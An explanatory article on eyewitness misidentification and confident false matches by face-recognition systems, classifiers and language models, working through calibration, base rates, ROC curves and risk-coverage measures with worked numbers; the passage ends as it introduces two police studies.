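# Eyewitness misidentification and confident AI recognitions: when confidence predicts accuracy

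## What a confident false match is

Eyewitness misidentification occurs when a witness identifies an innocent person as the one who committed a crime. Most witnesses who make this mistake are sincere, and many are certain by the time the case reaches court. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions by 2016, and that misidentification had contributed to more than 70% of them, far more than any other cause.

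Computers now identify people and things too, and they can fail in a similar way. Here, a recognizer is a learned system that assigns an identity or a category to an input, such as a program that matches faces or sorts photographs. It usually gives its answer a score, and sometimes the score is high and the answer is wrong. A confident false match is a wrong recognition that comes with high confidence or a high score, whether from a witness or a machine. An overseer is anyone, such as a detective, judge or regulator, who must decide whether to act on a recognition without knowing the right answer.

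Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying when to believe a confident identification. Engineers have been asking a similar question about neural networks, the trained programs behind most current recognition systems. The two groups share many terms but don't always mean the same thing by them, especially "confidence".

### The mock-crime experiment

Police seldom learn for certain whether a witness was right, so psychologists stage crimes in which they know who did it. Participants watch, live or on video, as someone snatches a purse, plants a bomb or robs a person at a cash machine. Later each participant looks at a lineup, usually of photographs.

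In a target-present lineup, the culprit appears among fillers, usually five or seven people who look somewhat like him and whom the researchers know to be innocent. In a target-absent lineup, another filler takes the culprit's place, which simulates a case where police have the wrong man. The participant makes a decision and then rates their confidence in it.

The participant can pick the suspect (in a real lineup, the person police think may be the culprit), pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying the culprit isn't there.

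| Decision | Culprit present | Culprit absent | What police could tell at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect identification | Correct | Error | Not whether it is right |
| Filler identification | Error | Error | The witness is wrong |
| Rejection | Error | Correct | Not whether it is right |

Researchers can fill in the middle columns because they built the lineup. Police have only the last column, where the only error they can see is a witness picking a filler. A witness who does this confidently has made a confident false match, but nobody will charge the filler. To police, a witness who confidently picks an innocent suspect looks the same as one who confidently picks a guilty suspect.

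This is also why lineups include fillers. A witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, and police will know the pick is wrong because fillers are known to be innocent. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, police can't detect a wrong guess this way.

Nobody in a laboratory target-absent lineup is suspected of anything, so researchers have to decide who counts as the innocent suspect. Some appoint one, most naturally the filler who replaced the culprit. Others count every pick from target-absent lineups and divide by the number of people in the lineup. If 1,000 participants each pick someone at random from a six-person target-absent lineup, that method gives about 167 identifications of an innocent suspect. It assumes a perfectly fair lineup, in which no face draws more picks than the others. Wixted and Wells point out that in any one study the replacement may by chance attract more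 or fewer picks than the average filler.

### What a recognizer does

The simplest job for a recognizer is sorting an input into a fixed list of classes. Take a classifier whose list is cat, chicken and dog. Given a photograph, it computes one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative or larger than one, and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into shares of a whole. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results:

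share of class *j* = exp(logit *j*) / sum of exp(logit *k*) over all classes *k*

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning works through an example with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and their shares of the total are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier's answer is "chicken", with 69% confidence.

The shares depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding ten to all three leaves the shares unchanged. The shares also add up to one whatever the photograph shows, so softmax divides them among cat, chicken and dog even for a picture of a bicycle. Unless the designers include a "none of these" class, softmax alone has no equivalent of rejecting a lineup.

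Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two images show the same person, without choosing from a list of classes. A phone does this when it unlocks to its owner's face. A neural network turns each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and a short piece of code measures how close the two templates are, producing a similarity score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system will report a match. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the usual names for the two possible errors. A false positive occurs when the system reports a match between images of different people, and a false negative occurs when it reports no match between images of the same person. For a given matcher, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

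The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explicitly warns that similarity scores are not probabilities or a "percentage match", although they are easy to misread that way. Each developer picks a scale. Some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000 or from 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.9 is the highest possible score on one scale and close to the lowest on another. A low score also doesn't establish that the faces belong to different people, because two photographs of one person will score low if one of them is blurred enough.

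In a search, the software compares an image of an unknown person, the probe, with a gallery of stored images that have names attached, and ranks the stored faces by similarity. Any gallery image of the person in the probe is a mate, and images of everyone else are non-mates. NPL (2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes an accurate search as one that returns a mate among the candidates, preferably at the top, or returns no candidate scoring above the threshold if the gallery holds no mate.

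According to the National Academies, false matches arise mainly when the person in the probe image isn't in the gallery. Such a search is like a target-absent lineup. Yet criminal investigators usually search without a similarity threshold, so the software returns the closest faces whether or not the right one is among them. The person reviewing the list then has to decide whether any of them is a match.

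Sometimes the search and the lineup are two steps in the same case. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes police searching a gallery with a surveillance image, placing the top-ranked face in a photo lineup, and arresting the person based on the witness's pick. It lists nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from such a lineup. In a case like that, the witness mistakenly identifies someone the search had already falsely matched.

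### Three meanings of "confidence"

A witness's confidence is their own report of how sure they feel. Researchers record it on a scale, often from 0 to 100, that few police departments use. Because the report can change after the event, researchers recommend taking a confidence statement immediately. This is one of the "pristine conditions" they recommend, along with a single suspect, a fair lineup, a warning that the culprit may be absent, and an administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is.

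A network's confidence is a calculated number, and for a classifier it is normally the largest softmax share, the 0.69 for "chicken". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the network's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. But softmax guarantees only that the shares are positive and add up to one. It takes a test on fresh data to find out whether answers with a share of 0.69 are right 69% of the time. Face matchers use a similarity score in a comparable way, but that score isn't a probability, even on a scale from 0 to 1.

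The newest meaning of confidence comes from language models, which generate text, and vision-language models, which also take in images. When asked for an answer and its confidence, such a model may write "Confidence: 80%". *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence accurately, contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, whose confidence is a numeric output. The language model generates the 80% as text, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), just as it generated the answer.

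Such a model also has a confidence that can be computed, since the network assigns a probability to each token it writes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call the written figure verbalized confidence and the computed one token confidence. They held each model's answers fixed and measured the probability of those answers after the bare question and again after the full prompt that had produced them. Averaged over five models and four sets of questions, the score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The statement that a model was "73% confident" therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompt the figure was computed with.

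### Knowing the rate and knowing the case

Even a perfectly calibrated recognizer can be confident and wrong. Calibration means that confidence matches the share of right answers across a group of predictions. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The other 20 are wrong, but they have the same confidence of 0.8.

Suppose a transport police force searches faces from station cameras against a gallery. Over a year, 400 searches return a top candidate with a score above the force's threshold. Investigators eventually establish that the candidate was the right person in 380 of these searches and the wrong person in 20. If next year's searches resemble this year's, the chief can expect that acting on every such match without a second check will mean acting against about 20 wrong people. An officer with the next such match knows only that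 the odds are 19 to 1 that it is correct. Those odds may justify further inquiries, but the officer can't tell from them whether this match is one of the false ones.

Suppose someone reviews the files and finds that 40 of the 400 probes came from a camera mounted high above a staircase, and that all 20 false matches were among those 40. The yearly total and the scores are the same, but the officer can now check which camera took the picture. If it was the staircase camera, the match is as likely to be wrong as right, and if it was any other camera, last year's record contains no false matches. The officer still doesn't know whether the match is correct, and the pattern might not last, but the officer has a much better basis for deciding.

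A confidence signal can match a model's overall accuracy without helping to identify which answers are wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a small vision-language model to name the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time, and repeated the test with the pictures degraded in various ways. When he shrank the photographs severely and enlarged them again, the model got 92% right. Its written confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, so it was close to the model's actual accuracy in this one. But a randomly chosen right answer was only 50% likely to carry a higher written confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, no better than a coin toss. For the token probabilities behind the same answers, the figure was 95%. Only about eight answers were wrong, so both figures are rough, but their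 95% intervals (30–70% and 88–100%) don't overlap. Separating right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and a signal can have either discrimination or calibration without the other.

In the same experiment, when the photographs were severely darkened, the model got only 22% right, but its written confidence still averaged 0.87. An overseer who applies a rate measured under one set of conditions to darker pictures, or to searches in which fewer of the people sought are in the gallery, may be badly wrong.

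The question about overseers can then be put exactly. Write *s* for the reported confidence and *x* for whatever else the overseer can observe before acting. Predicting the rate means knowing

P(wrong | *s* is high)

for the kind of lineup or search at hand. Predicting the case means finding an *x* for which

P(wrong | *s* is high, *x*)

comes out near one for some confident matches and near zero for others. The second is also a rate, strictly speaking, only for a much narrower group, so the difference is one of degree, and an overseer can be anywhere between a single average for all confident matches and a near-verdict on each. Much depends on what may go into *x*. The quality of the probe can, and so can the way police came to suspect this person, or how long the witness took to decide. The right answer can't, since an overseer who had it would have no need of the recognition.

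## Why confidence can predict accuracy, and how to measure whether it does

Confidence can predict accuracy only if right and wrong identifications tend to feel different to the witness. Signal detection theory, a general account of decisions based on noisy evidence, is the usual explanation of how they might feel different. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, note that the theory is also used in medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and the search for cracks in aircraft wings.

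### Memory strength and confidence

Suppose police show a witness a single face. The theory represents how well the face matches the witness's memory as one number, the memory strength. Culprits' faces tend to produce high numbers because they created the memories. The numbers still vary, since some witnesses had a long look in good light and others barely saw the culprit. Innocent people's faces produce lower numbers on average, but these vary too, since some innocent people look more like the culprit than others do. On a graph, the two groups form overlapping humps, so almost any memory strength could come from either group.

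The witness makes an identification if the strength passes a cut-off, which psychologists call a criterion. This criterion can change. Gronlund and Benjamin describe one witness who is determined that someone be punished for the crime and so accepts a weak match, and another who requires a stronger match after police warn that the culprit may be absent. Each higher level of confidence has a higher criterion, so a witness is hesitant about a face that barely passes the lowest criterion and confident about one that passes the highest.

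Wixted and Wells illustrate this with example numbers. High-confidence identifications occur in 37% of tests where the face is the culprit's and in 2% of tests where it is an innocent person's. For medium confidence the figures are 13% and 4%, and for low confidence 13% and 9%. If the two kinds of test are equally common, a high-confidence identification is right 37 times in 39, or about 95% of the time, and a low-confidence one is right 13 times in 22, or about 59%.

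If we assume both humps are bell curves, we can estimate their averages and spreads from these percentages. With the innocent faces' average strength set to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, the three criteria fall at about 1.0, 1.6 and 2.1, and the culprits' faces average about 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The average culprit's face is therefore not familiar enough to reach the high-confidence criterion of 2.1. High confidence is still informative because more than a third of culprits' faces reach that criterion and hardly any innocent faces do.

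In the simplest version of the model for lineups, the witness finds the strongest match among the six faces and compares only that one with the criteria. Wixted and Mickes (2025) fit this version to both police and laboratory data in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. With the numbers above, the chance that at least one of six innocent faces passes the lowest criterion is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. In a fair lineup, the innocent suspect is picked in a sixth of those cases, so his risk of being picked is about 10%, compared with 15% if police had shown his face alone. For high-confidence picks, his risk is 1.9% instead of 2%. In this model, fillers protect an innocent suspect mostly from hesitant witnesses and hardly at all from confident ones.

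The model also implies that confidence stops being a good guide to accuracy when something other than the crime makes a face familiar. Suppose the witness has already seen every face in an earlier procedure, which adds 1 to each strength, but keeps the same criteria. The share of innocent faces that pass the highest criterion rises from 2% to about 15%, while the share of culprits rises only from 37% to 63%. High-confidence accuracy falls from 95% to 81%, even though the witness's memory of the crime is no worse. Wixted and Wells give this explanation for the danger of repeated identification tests.

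A poor view is different because the witness usually knows about it. The likelihood-ratio theory of memory predicts that people who know their memory is weak will require a stronger match before they say they are certain. Wixted and Mickes looked for this effect in an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 participants saw a culprit at simulated distances from 10 to 210 feet. They estimated that the criterion for high confidence rose with distance. High-confidence suspect identifications fell from more than 400 at 10 feet to 33 at 210 feet, where about 89% were still correct, though that percentage is a rough estimate because it is based on so few identifications.

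### The base rate

All the accuracies above depend on how often the person sought is there to be found. The 95% assumed that half the tests included the culprit. For any other share, write *h* for the rate of identifications at some confidence level when the suspect is guilty, *f* for the rate when he is innocent, and *b* for the base rate, the share of lineups whose suspect is guilty. Bayes' theorem then gives

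P(guilty | identified at that confidence) = *h* × *b* / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With Wixted and Wells's illustrative percentages, the results are:

| Lineups with a guilty suspect | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 76% | 59% |
| 35% | 91% | 64% | 44% |
| 10% | 67% | 27% | 14% |
| 1% | 16% | 3% | 1% |

Counting lineups makes the bottom row easier to believe. Out of 10,000 lineups, 100 contain the culprit, and in 37 of those the witness confidently picks him. The other 9,900 contain an innocent suspect, and in 2% of those, or 198, the witness confidently picks the suspect. So 37 of the 235 confident identifications are right. The witnesses in both rows have the same memories and caution.

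*Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) gives the same theorem using odds, which is quicker to use. The odds of guilt after an identification equal the odds beforehand multiplied by *h*/*f*. For high confidence, *h*/*f* is 18.5, so a confident identification is more likely wrong than right if fewer than about one lineup in twenty contains the culprit. For low confidence, *h*/*f* is only 1.4, so the identification barely changes the odds.

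The accuracy of strong evidence therefore depends less on the base rate than the accuracy of weak evidence does. Wixted and Wells show this with data from an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues. When they raised the base rate in the formula from 30% to 80%, high-confidence accuracy rose from 87.7% to 98.5%, and low-confidence accuracy from 62.8% to 94.0%. Asking witnesses how sure they are is therefore most useful to police forces that often have the wrong suspect. Confident witnesses were right about 25 percentage points more often than hesitant ones at a base rate of 30%, but less than five points more often at 80%.

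Police don't know their own base rate. It depends partly on how much evidence detectives want before they put someone in a lineup, and Wixted and Wells cite a national survey in which more than a third of US investigators thought they needed none. But the counts of who gets picked provide some information about it. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should be picked about as often as the average filler, so if suspects are picked much more often, and with higher confidence, many of them must be guilty. Wixted and Mickes (2025) fit their model to find the base rate that best reproduces such counts. To check the method, they pooled Ayala and colleagues' lineups with and without the culprit, as police records do. The model estimated base rates of 45% and 60% for the two lineup formats, and the true rates were 50% and 61%. The same method gave an estimate of 35% for lineups in Houston.

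Even a known base rate applies only to one stage of a case. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, 98% of them correct. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty and only 294 go to court, 40% of the defendants at trial are innocent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If guilty suspects are twice as likely as innocent ones to be prosecuted, and a quarter of the guilty defendants choose trial, confident identifications are 96% correct even in court. But a juror can't apply the lineup figure at trial without considering which suspects pleaded guilty or were never prosecuted.

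### Why the correlation misled people

For decades psychologists measured the link between confidence and accuracy by coding each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then correlating these codes with the confidence ratings. Early studies generally found correlations between 0 and 0.2. A 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues found 0.41 when it counted only witnesses who picked someone. Courts took the low correlations to mean that confidence was close to worthless. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" when it advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

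A low correlation doesn't show that, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996. Imagine witnesses who are perfectly calibrated. Half of them state 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half state 80% and are right 80% of the time. Nobody could ask for more honest ratings, but the correlation is only about 0.22. When calibration is perfect, the coefficient reduces to

*r* = standard deviation of confidence / √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

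where *p* is the overall share of right answers. Here the ratings lie 0.1 either side of their average and *p* is 0.7, so *r* is 0.1/0.458. If the ratings were 50% and 100% instead, and still perfectly calibrated, *r* would be 0.58. If they were 0% and 100%, it would be 1. The calibration is the same in all three cases and only the spread of the ratings differs. A laboratory where everyone watches the same film from the same distance is likely to produce a narrow spread, and therefore a low correlation, however well the witnesses judge themselves.

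Wixted and Wells wanted to reanalyze older experiments by confidence level, so they asked for the raw results of the 30 experiments in one table of the 1995 meta-analysis. They could get only three. In those three, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37, which means confidence "explained" 14% of the variation in accuracy. Yet on average, an identified suspect was guilty 61% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 97% of the time at the highest. Three experiments is a small sample, although their correlations were close to those of the full set. They still show that a correlation under 0.4 can occur even when confident witnesses are nearly always right.

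### From the calibration curve to the suspect

A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence, with confidence on the horizontal axis. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal. Wixted and Wells reproduce a curve from a 2006 study by Brewer and Wells. Among witnesses who picked someone, those with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in that study were 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify.

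By this curve, the most confident witnesses were overconfident, but the curve counts filler picks as errors. That is fair when judging the witness, who was trying to find the culprit and failed. But juries never hear about filler picks. They need to know how often *suspects* picked at this level of confidence are guilty.

In 2015 the psychologist Laura Mickes introduced the confidence-accuracy characteristic, a curve that answers this question by leaving the fillers out. At each confidence level it shows suspect-identification accuracy:

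guilty suspects identified / (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

The diagonal has no special meaning on this graph. If half the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who choose at random will be right about half the time when they pick the suspect, so the curve starts at around 50% even if their stated confidence is zero. Because the diagonal doesn't matter, the confidence scale can be anything that runs from low to high, including the three or four verbal categories a police force might use.

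Many older studies published only calibration curves, so Wixted and Wells had to convert them. Take a group of equally confident witnesses, 90 of whom picked the culprit while 10 picked someone from a six-person lineup without him. (The usual calibration formula leaves out fillers picked when the culprit is present.) The calibration score is 90%. If the 10 wrong picks fell evenly on the six people, about 1.7 of them landed on the innocent suspect, and suspect-identification accuracy is 90/91.7, or about 98%. In general, for a calibration score *a*₁ and a lineup of *n* people,

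*o* = *a*₁ / (1 − *a*₁)  and  *a*₂ = *o* / (*o* + 1/*n*)

Here *o* is 9, and 9/(9 + 1/6) is 0.98. The effect is much larger for low scores. In Wixted and Wells's example of an eight-person lineup, a calibration score of 50% becomes 89%.

Accuracy rises from 90% to 98% only if the wrong picks are spread evenly across the lineup. If the innocent suspect attracts half of them because he looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, accuracy is 95%. If he attracts all of them, it stays at 90% and the fillers give him no protection. Starting from a calibration score of 50% in a six-person lineup, the same three assumptions give 86%, 67% and 50%. The more the formula raises a score, the more harm a mistaken assumption about the lineup can do.

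One remedy is to divide the wrong picks by a number smaller than the head count. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* reports an experiment that used each lineup's functional size, an estimate of how many members are in effect competing for the picks. The functional sizes of the two lineups were 3.61 and 4.74. Using these instead of 6 in the formula lowers the 98% only slightly, to 97.0% and 97.7%. But functional size doesn't show which members attract the most picks. If the suspect is one of them, the corrected figure is still too high.

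The conversion also depends on the base rate in the original studies, where about 50% of lineups contained the culprit. If only one in ten did, the 98% would drop to 86%.

### Discrimination

A police force choosing between two lineup procedures wants the one that best separates guilty suspects from innocent ones, whatever the base rate and however cautious the witnesses. For many years researchers compared procedures by the ratio *h*/*f*, combining witnesses of every confidence level. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that this measure is flawed because the ratio changes with how willing witnesses are to pick someone, as well as with how well they can tell people apart.

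A worse procedure can have a higher ratio of correct to mistaken identifications if its witnesses are more cautious. In an example from Wixted and Mickes's 2018 paper, witnesses under procedure A identify 80% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones, a ratio of 16. Under procedure B they identify 60% and 2%, a ratio of 30. But if police using A tell witnesses to pick only if they are quite sure, and the rates drop to 65% and 2%, then A catches more culprits than B while misidentifying the same share of innocent suspects.

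The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, avoids this by showing every level of caution at once. Researchers first count only the most confident identifications and plot *h* against *f*. Then they add the next level of confidence and plot again, and so on down to the guesses. The area under the curve, if it covers the full range, is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty suspect gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for ratings made at random and 1 for perfect separation. (In a fair six-person lineup *f* can't go above one sixth even if every witness picks someone, so researchers compare only part of the area.)

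*Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* includes a study with few enough answers to calculate the area by hand. A showup is a test with one face and no fillers. In 118 tests with the culprit's face, participants answered "definitely old" (meaning they had seen him before) 72 times, "probably old" 28 times and "guess old" once. In 109 tests with an innocent face, they never answered "definitely old" and answered "probably old" seven times. Comparing the answers in every guilty–innocent pair, including those where participants rejected the face, gives an area of 0.94; the study reports 0.95. The theoretical counterpart is *d*′, the distance between the two humps in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts the rates of correct and false identification, 85.6% and 6.4%, to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first, so *d*′ = 1.06 − (−1.52) = 2.58.

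Every "definitely old" identification in this study was right, which is good evidence of discrimination but does not rule out rare errors. With 109 innocent faces and no confident mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, confident identifications would be about 96% correct with a base rate of 50%, but only 71% with a base rate of 10%. An overseer who relied on the laboratory figure of 100% in a setting where most suspects are innocent could badly overestimate the accuracy of confident identifications.

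Engineers draw the same curve for face matchers, with mates in place of guilty suspects and non-mates in place of innocent ones. But people who study the confidence of classifiers and language models usually use "area under the curve" to mean how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. (This was the 95% and the coin toss in Ferdous's food photographs.) For the showup data, that means comparing the 101 correct identifications with the seven false ones, which gives an area of about 0.85 instead of 0.94. The 0.85 is rough because there were only seven errors. Since the two areas measure different things, a reader who finds "AUC" in a paper should check which it is. An overseer who has just received an identification needs the one that compares right answers with wrong ones.

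### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

Engineers often reduce a calibration curve to one number, the expected calibration error, which was the main measure in Guo and colleagues' study of neural networks. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

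ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

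Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. In the transport police example from the previous section, high-scoring matches were right 95% of the time overall but only half the time when the picture came from the staircase camera. If the software had labeled all of those matches "95%", its calibration error would have been zero.

The risk-coverage curve is closer to what an overseer does with a score. The overseer accepts answers above some threshold and sends the rest to a person or throws them out. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

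coverage = accepted answers / all answers

risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Lowering the confidence threshold traces the curve. With Wixted and Wells's illustrative witnesses and equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, accepting only high-confidence identifications covers half of all identifications at a risk of 5%. Adding medium-confidence ones raises coverage to 72% and risk to 11%, and accepting all of them raises risk to 19%.

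Changing the base rate affects these measures very differently. Suppose someone tests the same witnesses when 50% of suspects are guilty, labels each of their three confidence levels with the accuracy found in that test (95%, 76% and 59%), and then uses those labels when only 10% of suspects are guilty.

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence accuracy | 95% | 67% |
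| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.42 |
| Area under the curve, right against wrong answers | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Risk when accepting high confidence only | 5% | 33% |
| Risk when accepting everything | 19% | 68% |

The area stays at 0.76 because it depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right identifications and among the wrong ones. Neither distribution has changed, only how many identifications there are of each kind. The area is therefore a good measure for comparing procedures or recognizers, but an engineer who moves a recognizer to a new setting and rechecks only the area will miss a more than sixfold rise in the share of confident false matches.

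The opposite mistake is to check only calibration. Suppose a recognizer reports 99% confidence in every answer and makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.99, so the calibration error is zero. But right and wrong answers all have the same score, so the area under the curve is 0.5. The risk-coverage curve is flat at 1%, because discarding half the answers also discards half the errors. The correlation can't be calculated, since confidence never varies. An overseer can predict that about 100 answers will be wrong but can't tell from the scores which ones.

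A second recognizer might make the same 100 errors but report 60% confidence whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.40, which is very poor, but an overseer who rejects every answer below 58% will catch every error and lose no right answers. Someone with a set of checked answers could also remove the calibration error by relabeling the 60% as 100% and the 55% as 0%. Relabeling can't help the first recognizer, because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

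People sometimes summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. That area depends on both how well the scores rank the answers and how many errors there are. The first recognizer rarely errs, so its area is 0.01, which looks excellent. A much less accurate recognizer could easily have a larger area even if its scores were useful.

### When the right answer is always available

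Wixted and Wells describe an imaginary police force, the "Perfect Detectives PD", whose suspect is always the culprit. Its base rate, *b*, is 100%, so every identification of a suspect is correct, however unreliable the witnesses are. If shown an innocent suspect, the witnesses might pick that person 2% of the time or 50% of the time, but the force's records would look the same because the formula multiplies that rate, *f*, by 1 − *b*, which is zero.

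A standard test of an image classifier is much like a set of lineups that all include the culprit. If the classes are cat, chicken and dog, every photograph in the test set shows one of the three. Every mistake the classifier makes is therefore a confusion between listed classes, like that of a witness who picks a filler when the culprit is present. The test contains no equivalent of the target-absent lineup, so it can't measure how often the classifier is confident when no available answer is right.

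Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 600 of 1,000 test photographs and is right about 594 of them, or 99%. Its owners then use it on new pictures, one in five of which shows something other than the animals on its list. Out of every 1,000 new pictures, 800 show a listed animal, and about 480 of those get high scores, nearly all correctly. The other 200 have no right answer, so any high score among them is a confident false match. If the classifier gives high scores to 5% of these 200, its confident answers will be 97% correct overall. If it gives high scores to 30%, the figure is 88%, and at 60% it is 79%. The original test results would be the same in all three cases, including the calibration error, the area under the curve and the risk-coverage curve, because the test set contained only listed animals.

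The same goes for a face-search test in which every person searched for is in the gallery. It measures how often the software ranks the right person first, but it leaves out searches for people who aren't in the gallery. The National Academies' report identifies those searches as the main source of false matches.

Testers can add inputs that have no right answer, as psychologists do with target-absent lineups. The error rate they measure will depend on which inputs they choose. For example, a classifier that gives low scores to bicycles may still label a fox as a dog with high confidence.

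## Eyewitness confidence under pristine conditions

The case for believing a confident witness is strongest when the witness first looks at a properly run lineup. Wixted and Wells call such a test "pristine" if it meets five conditions, which come from a 1998 white paper by Wells, Small and colleagues for the American Psychology-Law Society. Each condition removes a reason, other than memory, that a witness might pick an innocent suspect or sound sure of the pick.

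1. The lineup has one suspect and the rest are fillers, so most guesses land on someone police know to be innocent.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out. If the witness described a man with a mustache and only the suspect has one, anybody who had heard the description could pick him. Researchers check for this with "mock witnesses", people who never saw the crime and try to find the suspect from the description alone.
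3. The administrator warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. Witnesses often arrive intending to find the offender, and they need to know that picking nobody may be the right answer. If someone has already led them to expect the culprit, the warning loses most of its effect, as Quinlivan and colleagues found in a 2012 experiment.
4. The administrator doesn't know who the suspect is, and so can't steer the witness toward him or show approval afterward. A small department with no officer to spare can get a similar result by shuffling the photographs in folders, so that the administrator can't see which one the witness is looking at.
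5. The administrator records the witness's confidence at once, before anyone's comments can change it.

None of the five concerns the crime itself, such as how far away the culprit stood or how dark it was.

### Fifteen experiments

Wixted and Wells found 20 experiments that tested adults with lineups meant to be fair and asked for confidence within five minutes of the decision. Fifteen of them used a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Across those 15, suspect-identification accuracy averaged 63.7% for witnesses with 0–20% confidence and 97.1% for witnesses with 90–100% confidence. Accuracy varied widely between experiments at low confidence, from 37.5% to 83.3%, but only from 94.2% to 99.7% at high confidence, even though the experiments used different films, faces and delays.

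Wixted and Wells calculated most of these figures by reading points off published calibration curves and applying the formula from the previous section, which assumes that wrong picks spread evenly over the lineup. In a six-person lineup, 97.1% corresponds to a calibration score of about 85%. If the innocent suspect instead attracts half of the wrong picks, accuracy drops to 92%.

Most of the experiments didn't report how often witnesses picked each face, so nobody can check the assumption for individual lineups. Wixted and Wells rely on the average instead. The experimenters chose the culprit's replacement by the same rule as the other fillers, so across many experiments witnesses should pick him no more often than the average filler. This is a good argument for laboratory lineups but a weaker one for police lineups, where the suspect is sometimes there because he looks like the culprit.

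In most of these experiments, about half the lineups contained the culprit. If only 35% had, the same witnesses would have been correct about 95% of the time when highly confident and about 49% of the time when least confident.

Confident identifications were less accurate in at least one experiment with fair lineups. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed participants a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye, and then tested some of them with lineups in which every face had the feature or none visibly did. Confident identifications of suspects from those lineups were about 86% correct. Wixted and Wells found no obvious explanation and concluded that researchers don't yet fully understand what determines the accuracy of confident witnesses.

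### How 0.41 came to mean "weak"

The correlation of 0.41 in the 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues was well above most earlier results, so confidence seemed at the time to be a better indicator of accuracy than previously thought. By the usual conventions in psychology, 0.41 is between a medium effect (0.30) and a large one (0.50).

Later authors cited the same meta-analysis in support of the opposite conclusion. Wixted and Wells quote four papers from 2012 and 2013 that cite it and call confidence a poor or weak guide to accuracy. In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a court that one analysis had found a correlation of "only 0.41". The Association added that in one experiment as many as 40% of witnesses who picked someone with 90–100% confidence were mistaken. If that count includes filler picks, as such counts usually do, it exaggerates the danger to suspects. If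 errors are spread evenly across a six-person lineup, 60% accuracy over all picks means 90% accuracy when the suspect is picked.

Courts also tended to treat a witness's confidence at the lineup and at trial as the same thing. The jury instructions and rulings that Wixted and Wells quote from New Jersey, Connecticut and Georgia don't distinguish between the two. People who have seen confident witnesses help convict innocent defendants can easily believe that confidence means nothing, and a modest-looking correlation between confidence and accuracy seems to confirm it.

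The pessimists had some basis for their view, however. Sporer and colleagues (1995) thought they had found a useful signal in confidence, but they still advised experts to tell jurors that it is "far from a perfect indicator" (quoted in Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017, *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*).

### Two police studies

Participants in an experiment know that their choices won't send anyone to prison, so it matters whether real witnesses behave the same way. As of 2017, Wixted and Wells knew of only two police studies that used fair lineups with blind administrators and reported witnesses' confidence.

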